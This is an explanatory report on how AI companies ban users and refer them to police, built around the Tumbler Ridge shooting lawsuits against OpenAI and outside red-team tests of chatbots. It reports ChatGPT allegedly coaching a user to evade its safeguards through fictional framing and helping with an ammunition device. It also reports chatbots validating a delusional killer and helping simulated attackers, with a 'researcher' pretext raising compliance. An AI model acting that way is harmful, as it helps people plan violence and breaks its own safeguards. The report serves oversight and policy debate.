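Anthropic's threat intelligence team investigates the most serious cases. It looks for unusual activity, such as a spike in an account's use, and compares it with information from outside the company. It also watches social media and hacker forums.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including spying, online fraud, propaganda, surveillance of dissidents and attempts to develop weapons. In one case, a hacking group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic shared information with the authorities and other companies where it thought this appropriate. It chose the cases because they were notable or new, so they are not a representative sample of banned accounts.

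In another case, criminals stole a company's key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. It can be hard to tell who is responsible for such misuse, because requests made with a stolen key appear in the vendor's logs under the victim's account. Anthropic says that these thefts are difficult to detect without monitoring a customer's traffic for abnormal behaviour. Banning the account stops the thief but also cuts off an innocent customer.

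### Warnings, bans and appeals

Anthropic warns users if it believes their prompts violate its usage policy, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. For business customers that use the API, the warnings depend on the amount of violating activity across the whole account. A company with thousands of end users could therefore receive a warning because of a few of them. Anthropic may ban an account for repeated violations of the usage policy, for breaking its terms of service, or for being created in a country it doesn't serve. It doesn't promise a warning before every ban.

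It is also unclear how often a person reviews a case before Anthropic bans the account. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older, undated statement, describes automatic actions based on rules and thresholds, with staff reviewing difficult cases and auditing the automated systems. Anthropic banned an average of about 63,000 accounts a day in the first half of 2026, so staff seem very unlikely to have read conversations from each one.

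To appeal, a user logs in to the banned account and fills in a form, and the safeguards team can then investigate. Anthropic doesn't set a deadline for its reply and has warned that replies are taking longer than normal. Users can still delete a banned individual account and can usually export their data, although Anthropic may restrict what they export depending on the violation.

### What the ban figures show

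Anthropic publishes the number of bans, appeals and successful appeals every six months. The percentages in this table are calculated from its rounded figures.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals as a share of appeals | Reversals as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
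| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Anthropic doesn't explain why bans rose so sharply in 2026. It may have begun to count more kinds of violation. In its reports for late 2024 and early 2025, Anthropic mentioned only violations of its usage policy. In its report for the second half of 2025, it added violations of its terms of service and of its rules on supported countries. That change in wording can't explain the jump by itself, because there were still only 1.45 million bans in that period.

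Anthropic may also have gained many more users, faced more accounts that spammers created in bulk, or enforced its rules more strictly against rival developers and people in unsupported countries. It doesn't break down its bans by reason, so outsiders can't tell which of these mattered most. Child abuse material can account for only a tiny share of the bans. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026, which would be about 0.13% of the bans even if every report had led to a separate one.

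There were about eight times as many bans and appeals as in the previous six months, but 25 times as many reversals. This might mean that Anthropic was making more mistakes, that its reviewers had become more generous, or that more people with a good case were appealing.

People who appeal aren't a random sample of people who are banned, so the 10.6% isn't a reliable estimate of the share of all bans that were wrong. Someone who uses Claude for work every day has a strong reason to appeal. A spammer with 5,000 automated accounts may open new ones instead, and each of the 5,000 counts as a separate ban.

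The 0.37% isn't an error rate either, because it leaves out mistaken bans that nobody appealed. Some people who lose an account by mistake will switch to another chatbot instead of appealing. Anthropic also decides the appeals itself, so a mistaken ban that it upholds looks the same in the figures as a correct one. Some appeals may also concern bans from an earlier period.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received about 35 appeals and reversed four bans for every 1,000 it issued. These figures don't show how many bans were mistaken. If only four of every 1,000 bans were wrong, and all four people appealed and won, the error rate would be 0.4%. But the figures would be the same if 200 were wrong and most of those people did not appeal, which would make the error rate 20%.

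Anthropic could get a better estimate by having independent reviewers examine a random sample of bans, including ones that nobody appealed. It would also need to ask some of the users for evidence, because reviewers who saw only the hospital trainer's conversation would probably have upheld her ban.

### Complaints from users and organisations

Some banned users complain that they never find out what they did wrong. No AI Lockout, a campaign against unexplained account closures, says ordinary users get only "a form and silence", while people who complain publicly sometimes get a company's attention. The campaign wants every appeal to get a real review and a real reason.

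TechCrunch reported a case that fits this complaint, in which Anthropic suspended the account of Peter Steinberger, creator of the popular AI agent tool OpenClaw, over "suspicious" activity. Anthropic restored his access within hours, after the suspension had attracted public attention. An Anthropic engineer replied that the company had never banned anyone for using OpenClaw, but didn't explain what had looked suspicious. Anthropic might have corrected the mistake even without the publicity.

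A ban on an organisation can stop many people from working at once. Belo, an Argentine startup, lost access to more than 60 Claude accounts after receiving what it called a vague notice of a policy violation, according to Tom's Hardware. The company said its only way to appeal was an online form. It got its access back after about 15 hours.

In another complaint about an organisation-wide suspension, a customer said that its administrators had been locked out while its API keys kept working, and that Anthropic had still sent it a renewal bill. Anthropic hasn't confirmed this. If it is accurate, the customer could still run up API charges, but its administrators couldn't log in to check what was happening.

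Anthropic now has a separate procedure for members of organisations it has paused because of unusual activity. Members see which organisation is on hold when they log in, and can click "Request a review" to ask the safeguards team to look again. Anthropic doesn't say how long a review takes or whether it will explain the decision.

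## OpenAI's ban of the Tumbler Ridge attacker and the question of telling the police

A user whose account has been banned may still go on to hurt someone. In June 2025 OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. It decided not to tell the police about her. In February 2026 she killed eight people. Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI in California, partly over that decision.

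### From the ban to the lawsuits

OpenAI flagged and banned the account after Van Rootselaar had repeatedly described scenes of gun violence. Staff discussed whether to call the police and decided against it, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). OpenAI says its reviewers did not identify "credible and imminent planning", which it required before contacting the police, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*.

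Van Rootselaar then opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI has acknowledged both the ban and the second account, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. The attack injured dozens more. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police to the banned account. OpenAI has since argued in court that it had no legal duty to do so.

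A Vancouver law firm filed dozens of lawsuits for the victims in a US federal court in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. OpenAI first asked the court to dismiss them, arguing that they belonged in British Columbia, as Weichel reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026) on 18 September. The company pointed out that the witnesses and records were there, and that the cases raised questions about the province's own police, schools, gun laws and mental health care. Three days later, British Columbia sued OpenAI in California. OpenAI had relied heavily on the province's interest in hearing the cases at home, and the province's decision to sue in California probably weakened that argument.

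### What the plaintiffs allege

No court has decided whether the plaintiffs' claims are true. British Columbia alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police about conversations that staff had flagged as dangerous, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. EconoTimes describes a complaint that mentions two such recommendations. The province also accuses OpenAI of failing to deliver promised safety reforms, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). Plaintiffs have also suggested a financial motive connected with a share sale.

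OpenAI's and the plaintiffs' accounts don't necessarily contradict each other. A reviewer might have concluded that the conversations didn't meet the company's written test but recommended a referral anyway because they were frightening. The internal messages from June 2025 would show whether the leaders applied the test or overruled the people who were supposed to apply it.

Other allegations concern ChatGPT's answers. Mother Jones, an American magazine, reported in September that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. In November the magazine reported, citing unnamed sources, that ChatGPT had called an ammunition device she had 3D-printed "super cute" and later advised her on how to improve it. Niki Sharma, a British Columbia legislator and former attorney general, called the allegations "deeply disturbing".

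OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. It told the court that ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The plaintiffs say that updates in autumn 2025 made it easier for her to get violent material. OpenAI replies that after a series of cautious answers she complained about the new version and said she would use other AI tools. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%, according to IT之家.

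The 1,800 refusals are hard to interpret without the total number of violent prompts. The system would have refused 90% of them if she had sent 2,000, but only 9% if she had sent 20,000. The plaintiffs could also cite the figure as evidence of how persistently she asked. But a model normally refuses a prompt without any employee seeing it, so the refusals don't show that anyone at OpenAI knew about most of these conversations.

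### How OpenAI reviews violent conversations

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published about five days after Altman's apology was reported, describes how the company handles possible violence. As with other violations, automated systems flag possible cases. Trained staff then assess each one in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time.

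The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on for closer study. If OpenAI finds a violation serious enough for a ban, it aims to cut off access immediately. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to detect new ones. If OpenAI was using these measures in 2025, they failed to keep Van Rootselaar out.

A smaller number of cases get a deeper investigation, in which staff rate the overall risk against structured criteria. Experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Most bans for violence do not meet that threshold, and OpenAI does not report them to the police.

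This test is looser than the one OpenAI says its reviewers applied to Van Rootselaar. In June 2025 they were looking for credible and imminent planning, and a plan usually has a target, a weapon and a date. OpenAI now says its criteria are flexible because a dangerous user may not mention the target, means or timing to ChatGPT. Suppose a man spends three weeks writing about how much he hates his former colleagues, then asks how long the police take to reach an office park. A reviewer might not have referred him under the older test, because he hasn't described a plan, but could now decide that the risk is credible and imminent.

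It is less clear that the newer test would have led OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar. The test still requires an imminent risk, and she attacked the school eight months after the ban. In June 2025, even a reviewer who knew the date of the attack might not have called it imminent. Whether a referral would have prevented the killings depends on what the Canadian police already knew about her and what they could lawfully have done.

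OpenAI also has options short of calling the police. A parent can link their account to a teenager's, and since July 2026 OpenAI has alerted linked parents when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, according to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026). A parent may be able to lock up a gun or find a doctor the same day. But the alert reaches only parents who have linked their accounts, and it would do little good if the parent were also a danger. In October OpenAI also announced that ChatGPT would be able to end conversations fixated on violence and would have new limits on its answers about past attacks.

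### Referrals and government requests

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. The company hasn't published a figure for any earlier quarter, so outsiders can't tell how much the looser test increased the number. Rijo points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) that the company also hasn't disclosed which countries were involved or how many arrests followed.

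OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to two news reports as evidence. One concerned a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil accused of discussing, over two months, how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The police held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty. His detention began around 20 June, so OpenAI must have made this referral before the quarter it was describing.

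The police had more information in a Florida case described in IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). A 25-year-old man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend before the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and in May federal agents gave the local sheriff's office two months of his messages. Officers visited the woman, who had kept screenshots of his harassment and threats. He was soon arrested, and in August pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking. He received eight years' probation and no prison sentence.

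In both cases, investigators reportedly received the user's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. Without the replies, it is harder for them to tell a plan from a role-play whose scenario came from ChatGPT. They also can't see whether ChatGPT encouraged the user, which could matter to the defendant and would matter to anyone suing OpenAI. In Florida, the woman's screenshots gave the police evidence from outside the conversation. The published accounts of the Brazilian case don't mention any such evidence.

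OpenAI initiates referrals to the police, whereas government requests come from authorities seeking data about a user they are already interested in. In its policy for such requests, OpenAI (2026) commits to disclosing data only under valid legal process, or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI has reported figures on these requests for the second half of 2025, and its *Trust & transparency* gives the number of requests for the first half of 2026.

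| Type of request | Received, July–December 2025 | Led to disclosure | Accounts disclosed | Received, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content, such as names and payment details | 224 | 146 | 307 | 620 |
| Content, such as prompts and answers | 75 | 62 | 84 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 1 | 28 |

The table leaves out US national security requests, which companies may report only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 of them for the second half of 2025.

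Requests of all three kinds rose about 2.6-fold from one half-year to the next. But governments asked for the content of conversations only 146 times in the first six months of 2026, while OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the next three months. Unless content requests have risen very sharply since June, OpenAI now approaches the police about its users more often than governments ask it for users' conversations. It also granted only one of the ten emergency requests in late 2025. OpenAI doesn't explain why it turned down the other nine, but it doesn't seem to simply take an official's word that there is an emergency.

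Reports of child sexual abuse material are far more common than either, and a known image is much easier to recognise than an intention to kill. OpenAI sent 126,597 such reports to the US clearing house in the first half of 2026.

### False alarms among a billion users

Very few chatbot users are planning an attack, so even an accurate detector will mostly flag harmless people.

Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, and 100 of them are planning an attack. A detector catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags only 0.01% of everyone else. That is one harmless user in 10,000, but there are almost a billion harmless users:

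0.0001 × 999,999,900 ≈ 100,000 false alarms

The detector therefore flags about 100,090 people, of whom only 90, or about one in 1,100, are dangerous. If the vendor reported every flag, then for each real attacker the police would also receive more than a thousand reports about novelists, angry teenagers and people upset by the news. A detector with a tenth as many false alarms would still flag about 110 harmless people for each attacker.

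So the vendor needs people to review the flagged conversations. At 15 minutes per conversation, the review would take about 25,000 hours, or a month's work for roughly 170 people. A large vendor could afford that. Getting the judgements right is harder, because a reviewer would read about 1,100 harmless conversations for each dangerous one, and people tend to miss what they are looking for more often when it is rare.

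Suppose the reviewers are very good, and pass on 80 of the 90 attackers and only 1% of the false alarms. Investigators then study those cases more closely, and refer 60 of the 80 attackers and 5% of the remaining harmless users.

| Stage | Attackers | Harmless users | Attackers as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 999,999,900 | 0.00001% |
| Flagged by the detector | 90 | 100,000 | 0.09% |
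| Passed on by reviewers | 80 | 1,000 | 7.4% |
| Referred to the police | 60 | 50 | 55% |

The vendor now sends the police 110 names, and more than half of them belong to attackers. But it has missed 40 other attackers, ten because the detector never flagged them and 30 because staff reviewed them and decided not to call the police. If one of those 30 kills someone, the vendor will have a record that it read the conversations and did not call the police, as OpenAI had with Van Rootselaar.

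The vendor could respond by lowering its threshold. Suppose investigators now refer 75 of the 80 attackers, but also 300 of the 1,000 harmless users. The police receive 375 names, and one in five belongs to an attacker. The lower threshold adds 15 attackers and 250 harmless users to the referrals, or about 17 harmless users for each extra attacker.

Whether that is a good trade depends mostly on what the police do with a name. If an officer calls each of the 17 people and closes the file, the harm seems small compared with stopping a school shooting. If each of them spends 54 days in custody, the harm is very large. A vendor that sends reports to many countries can't control how the police respond, and may not even find out.

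The police can also check things that the vendor can't, such as whether the person owns a gun, has threatened someone before or has already had a visit from officers. This is the best argument for a lower threshold, since the vendor could pass on uncertain cases and let the police rule most of them out. A lower threshold works only if the police have time to check and treat a referral as a reason to look for evidence, not as evidence of guilt.

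The example favors the vendor by assuming that reviewers can clear 99% of the people the detector wrongly flagged. But reviewers mostly see the same text as the detector, so convincing fiction that the detector wrongly flags may well mislead them too.

These rates are hypothetical, and real ones would be more useful. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and says it will include relevant data. It has not promised to publish the outcomes of its referrals, and its October announcement did not include the number of accounts banned for violence, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes. Without those outcomes, nobody outside the company can tell whether its 200 referrals were mostly right or mostly wrong.

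### Whether OpenAI had a duty to warn

American law doesn't generally hold people liable for failing to prevent someone else's crime. The main exception in this dispute comes from a 1969 killing in California. A student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her about two months later.

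In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that when a therapist knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. California's legislature later narrowed this rule, making therapists liable for failing to protect someone only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim.

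OpenAI denies that it has a therapist's "special duty to warn" in such a case. It made this argument in a motion it filed weeks before a less redacted version became public on 7 December, according to IT之家.

The comparison with a therapist has a fair amount of merit. People tell ChatGPT things they tell nobody else, and it recommended professional help to Van Rootselaar hundreds of times. OpenAI also employs people to judge whether users are dangerous, and consults mental health experts about hard cases. The victims, by contrast, had no way of learning about the danger.

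But a therapist chooses to treat a patient, meets them and can ask what they meant, while a reviewer at OpenAI reads part of a stranger's conversation and can't question them. A duty to act on serious threats also produces few false alarms when a therapist has perhaps a few dozen patients, but it would produce a great many if applied to a billion users.

The requirement for an identifiable victim could be an even bigger obstacle for the plaintiffs. If Van Rootselaar described shootings in June 2025 without indicating whom she would attack, even a therapist in California might not have been liable for staying silent. The chat logs should help settle this. Canadian law may be slightly more favourable to the plaintiffs here. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), Canada's Supreme Court allowed a psychiatrist to reveal a client's confidential plans to kill prostitutes in one district of Vancouver, and accepted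 that an identifiable group could be enough. By that reasoning, the pupils of a particular school might count. But the court was deciding when a professional may break a confidence, and didn't decide whether there is ever a duty to do so.

OpenAI has also denied a duty to warn in Florida, where a woman is suing over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument would be harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI's staff discussed Van Rootselaar's account eight months before the attack.

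Even if OpenAI won on the duty to warn, the Tumbler Ridge cases would not end. The victims and their families also accuse the company of aiding and abetting the attack. That claim depends on what ChatGPT did for Van Rootselaar and what OpenAI knew, not on whether anyone called the police. If ChatGPT did help her improve an ammunition device, OpenAI would need a different defence for that.

### The order on the chat logs

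OpenAI asked to seal the conversations, but on 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled that it had not shown compelling reasons to do so. She called a "blanket" request "particularly inappropriate" when the press had already reported much of the material. She ordered the documents released on 8 December, apart from conversations containing "tactical advice and operational guidance" for making explosives or other weapons. The two sides must propose a narrow way of filing those under seal.

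OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law, the ongoing police investigation and the US Stored Communications Act. Corley answered that neither the Canadian police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it. The requests had been pending for more than a month, and no one in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest.

She also refused the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor. She wrote that a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". The order lets outsiders check both sides' descriptions of the conversations, but it doesn't decide whether OpenAI is liable.

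Corley's finding on the Stored Communications Act could matter to other users. The act limits when certain companies may disclose the messages they carry or store, with an exception for emergencies that involve a danger of death or serious injury. She found that OpenAI had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT. If other judges go further and rule that it doesn't apply, the act would not stop a vendor from telling the police about a user in a much less urgent case. Users would then depend mainly on the vendor's privacy promises and any other privacy law that covers them.

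### Whether monitoring makes a vendor more liable

The plaintiffs know about the June 2025 decision because OpenAI was monitoring its users. A company without classifiers or reviewers would have had no flag to ignore and no staff debate to leak. If courts punish vendors for what they knew, a cautious lawyer might advise a vendor to learn less about its users by storing fewer conversations or leaving monitoring to its business customers.

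Early internet companies similarly risked more liability if they screened what their users posted. In 1991 a New York federal court declined to hold CompuServe, an online service, liable for a defamatory newsletter that it distributed but had not reviewed. In 1995 a New York state court treated a rival, Prodigy, as the publisher of its users' messages, partly because Prodigy screened them for offensive content. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, a law that protects online services from most liability for what their users post, whether or not they moderate it. It is still disputed how far that law protects a company whose own model writes the answers.

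US law on child abuse material offers some reassurance. It requires vendors to report the material they find, but not to search for it. On the lawyer's reasoning, vendors should therefore avoid searching, yet OpenAI scans for it anyway. Vendors evidently have other reasons to search, including their reputation and their employees' consciences. The comparison is imperfect, because software can match a known image almost with certainty, while a search for murder plots will collect thousands of ambiguous conversations. Any of them might look like an obvious warning after a killing.

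Courts could reduce the incentive to avoid monitoring by asking whether a vendor took reasonable care overall. A vendor that deliberately avoided monitoring might then fare worse in court than one that monitored and made a defensible mistake. Legislators could also require vendors to refer a case to the police when staff conclude that a named or identifiable person faces a serious threat, and protect vendors from lawsuits over good-faith decisions to report or not to report. Without some such protection, a vendor can lower its legal risk by reporting almost everyone it flags, which would harm the innocent people in the example above.

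### The privacy objection

Some people object to referrals even when they work. The Florida case led to a guilty plea and may have saved a woman's life. It also prompted a Chinese commentary, 钛媒体's *ChatGPT报警后*, whose title asks who has the right to judge a person's chats. The commentary opens by asking readers whether they can believe that private thoughts confided to an AI might go straight to the police.

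American police normally need a search warrant to read a suspect's conversations with ChatGPT, and a judge must agree that there is good reason for one. When a vendor refers a user to the police, an employee of the vendor makes that decision, and the user gets no say. The US Constitution's limits on searches bind the government but generally not private companies, so a vendor can volunteer material that the police could not have obtained on a hunch. If a law forced vendors to search every conversation for violence, American courts might treat those searches as government searches.

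Referrals also cross borders. The Brazilian farmer's words went from an American company to American federal agents and then to his own government. Few people would object to reporting a threat to a child. But a user in a country that jails dissidents might write angrily about killing its president, and a reviewer abroad would have to decide whether to tell that president's police.

Fear of a referral could also stop people from talking to ChatGPT when it might have persuaded them to get help. Unwanted thoughts of hurting one's baby are fairly common among new parents and seldom lead to violence, but a parent who has them might stop asking about them. Someone who is planning an attack can switch to another vendor, or to an open-weight model on their own computer, where no reviewer will see the conversations. Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT that she would move to other AI tools because she disliked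 its cautious answers, and OpenAI says she then mostly stopped using it.

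## What other attacks and outside tests show about chatbots and violent extremism

Other attackers besides Jesse Van Rootselaar are known to have used chatbots. Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit, keeps a list of public cases in which people used AI as an assistant in terrorism, extremism or mass violence. By July 2026 it had found more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths (*AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT*, 2026). The list doesn't show how many of those people would have died without AI. It also leaves out any case in which nobody found or published the attacker's conversations.

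### Florida's lawsuit

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally on 1 June 2026, partly over ChatGPT's role in the attack. According to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the gunman asked ChatGPT how many victims it would take to get national attention and when the student union was busiest. Minutes before he started shooting, ChatGPT allegedly explained how to operate his handgun.

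Much of this account comes from a lawsuit that a victim's widow filed three weeks earlier, so the two complaints don't corroborate each other. The state also says nine people were killed in Tumbler Ridge, apparently counting the attacker.

Florida is suing OpenAI under its Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and under public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers the public. It argues that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe and reliable when it was neither. The shooting takes up only a few paragraphs of the complaint, which also covers suicides, invented legal citations and teenagers' emotional dependence on chatbots. These claims may be easier to prove than a claim over the deaths themselves. The state would have to show that OpenAI misled or endangered people, but probably not that the shooting happened because of ChatGPT.

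The defendants moved the case to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). On 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction that would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). He argues that OpenAI has admitted it can't regulate its own technology (Perry, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, 2026). The request about minors follows fairly directly from the complaint. The shooting is weaker grounds for freezing new models, because the gunman used a version of ChatGPT from April 2025 or earlier, and a newer one might be better at refusing.

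OpenAI has answered similar allegations in three private lawsuits over the shooting. It argues that chatbots aren't liable when a criminal uses factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The second argument matters because American courts can hold a manufacturer liable for a defective product even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. The widow has told the court that the First Amendment doesn't shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

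The argument about factual information is strongest for the question about the handgun, since the same answer is in the manufacturer's manual. It is weaker for the question about national attention because, if the allegation is true, ChatGPT put together an answer about what makes a school shooting newsworthy and gave it to a student who had been discussing political violence.

### What chatbots contributed to other attacks

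In January 2025 an American soldier shot himself in a truck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas just before the truck exploded. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and fireworks. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given him publicly available information and had warned him against illegal activity.

That May, a 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* includes the stabbing among attacks whose perpetrators may have used AI for planning. Florida also alleges that ChatGPT gave advice on hiding the evidence to the man accused of killing two University of South Florida students in 2026.

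In other cases, the attacker seems to have got agreement from the chatbot more than information. Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in 2025, had told ChatGPT that he suspected her of poisoning him. Florida alleges that ChatGPT told him he wasn't crazy. Soelberg was delusional rather than an extremist, but an earlier case was political. Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had told a companion chatbot on the Replika app that he was an assassin, and it had replied that it was impressed.

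None of these accounts shows that a chatbot gave an attacker knowledge he couldn't have found elsewhere. The chatbots' encouragement may have mattered more than the facts they supplied. Soelberg, for example, got replies calling his suspicions about his mother reasonable, which a search engine wouldn't have given him. It is very hard to tell whether any of the attacks would have gone ahead without the chatbot, because Soelberg and Chail both already had violent or paranoid ideas, and people with such ideas carried out attacks long before chatbots existed.

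### Tests with simulated attackers

Researchers can pose as attackers and count how often chatbots help, but they can't rerun a real attack without the chatbot to see what difference it made. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, ran such a test with the broadcaster CNN in November and December 2025. The researchers created accounts posing as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland and tried 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings. They tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. They did not test Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI.

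The Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* reports that, on average, the chatbots helped users plan violent attacks about three-quarters of the time and discouraged them in only 12% of cases. The headline quotes DeepSeek's parting words to a user who had asked about rifles. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. ChatGPT helped in 61% of cases, according to Harici's *AI chatbots including ChatGPT and DeepSeek helped users plan violent attacks*. Only Claude and My AI refused more often than they helped, and Claude discouraged the user in 76% of its answers. Character.AI actively encouraged violence in seven cases.

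The researchers collected more than 700 answers, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*, or about 70 per chatbot. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* called the findings limited in scope and statistical rigour. That criticism is fair for small differences, such as the gap of about two answers between Perplexity and Meta AI, but chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between ChatGPT and Meta AI. A bigger limitation is that these percentages don't show how dangerous the help was. Vendors have also replaced many of the models since December 2025, so the figures may not describe their current products.

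Tech Against Terrorism published a larger test in July 2026, which its director described in more detail in Hadley (2026), *Guardrails Under Test*. The organisation graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. It listed 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism and tested 26 of them, in English only. The testers asked each question in three versions, without follow-up. One version stated a harmful purpose, one gave no purpose, and one claimed that the user was a researcher.

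The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of answers, they began with a refusal or a warning but then gave the information. About a third of all answers gave what Hadley calls "uplift", meaning help beyond what an ordinary web search would provide.

That average includes two models whose safety training other people had deliberately removed, and which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. These two models don't account for most of the result. Even if every answer in which they complied also gave uplift, the figure for the other 25 models would still be about 28%, assuming each model gave the same number of answers.

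Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight family from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, were the safest. Two models from the French company Mistral ranked near the bottom with the stripped models. Hadley concludes that whether a model is open or closed isn't what separates safer models from less safe ones. The sample had only four closed models, so it is weak evidence about closed models in general. Claude's good result is more convincing because CCDH found a similar one using different questions and scoring.

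The models refused most often when asked about the most notorious weapons. They refused about 80% of the questions on explosives, but only about a third of those on some simpler weapons. Developers may have concentrated on the dangers they expected testers to ask about. Governments have also focused on notorious dangers. The American government's agreements to test models before release cover hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons. Anthropic's most heavily tested classifiers also cover weapons of mass destruction, but the attackers in Tumbler Ridge and at Florida State used guns.

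### Whether a stated purpose should matter

When testers claimed to be researchers, models complied with 42% of requests, up from 17%, even though the technical content was the same. Hadley considers this a structural weakness because anyone can claim to be a researcher.

Some of the increase is probably desirable. A historian who asks how a terrorist group organised itself should get a better answer than someone who announces a plan to copy it, just as the hospital trainer should get her fake payroll email. The model can't check whether a stated purpose is true, so a sensible rule would consider it when the answer would do little harm if misused and ignore it when the answer would help someone kill people. The overall figures don't show which kind of question caused the rise.

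### Help beyond a web search

Tech Against Terrorism tried to account for a common objection to such tests, that attackers could find the same information with a search engine. For each prompt, an AI agent ran equivalent web searches and collected what a competent person could have found in a similar time. The testers then graded how much the model's answer added.

On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond the public information, and nine gave accurate, usable instructions. This is much stronger evidence of danger than CCDH's percentages, but each model answered about 90 questions, so a single such answer is a low threshold. The test would also overstate a model's contribution if the agent missed a page that a determined person would have found.

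Hadley regards his figures as a lower bound, because a real user can rephrase a question or keep asking after a refusal. His point about persistence is a good one, since Van Rootselaar kept asking after hundreds of refusals. But a test of written answers doesn't measure whether an attacker understands the answer, gets the materials and goes through with the plan, and many plots fail at one of those steps.

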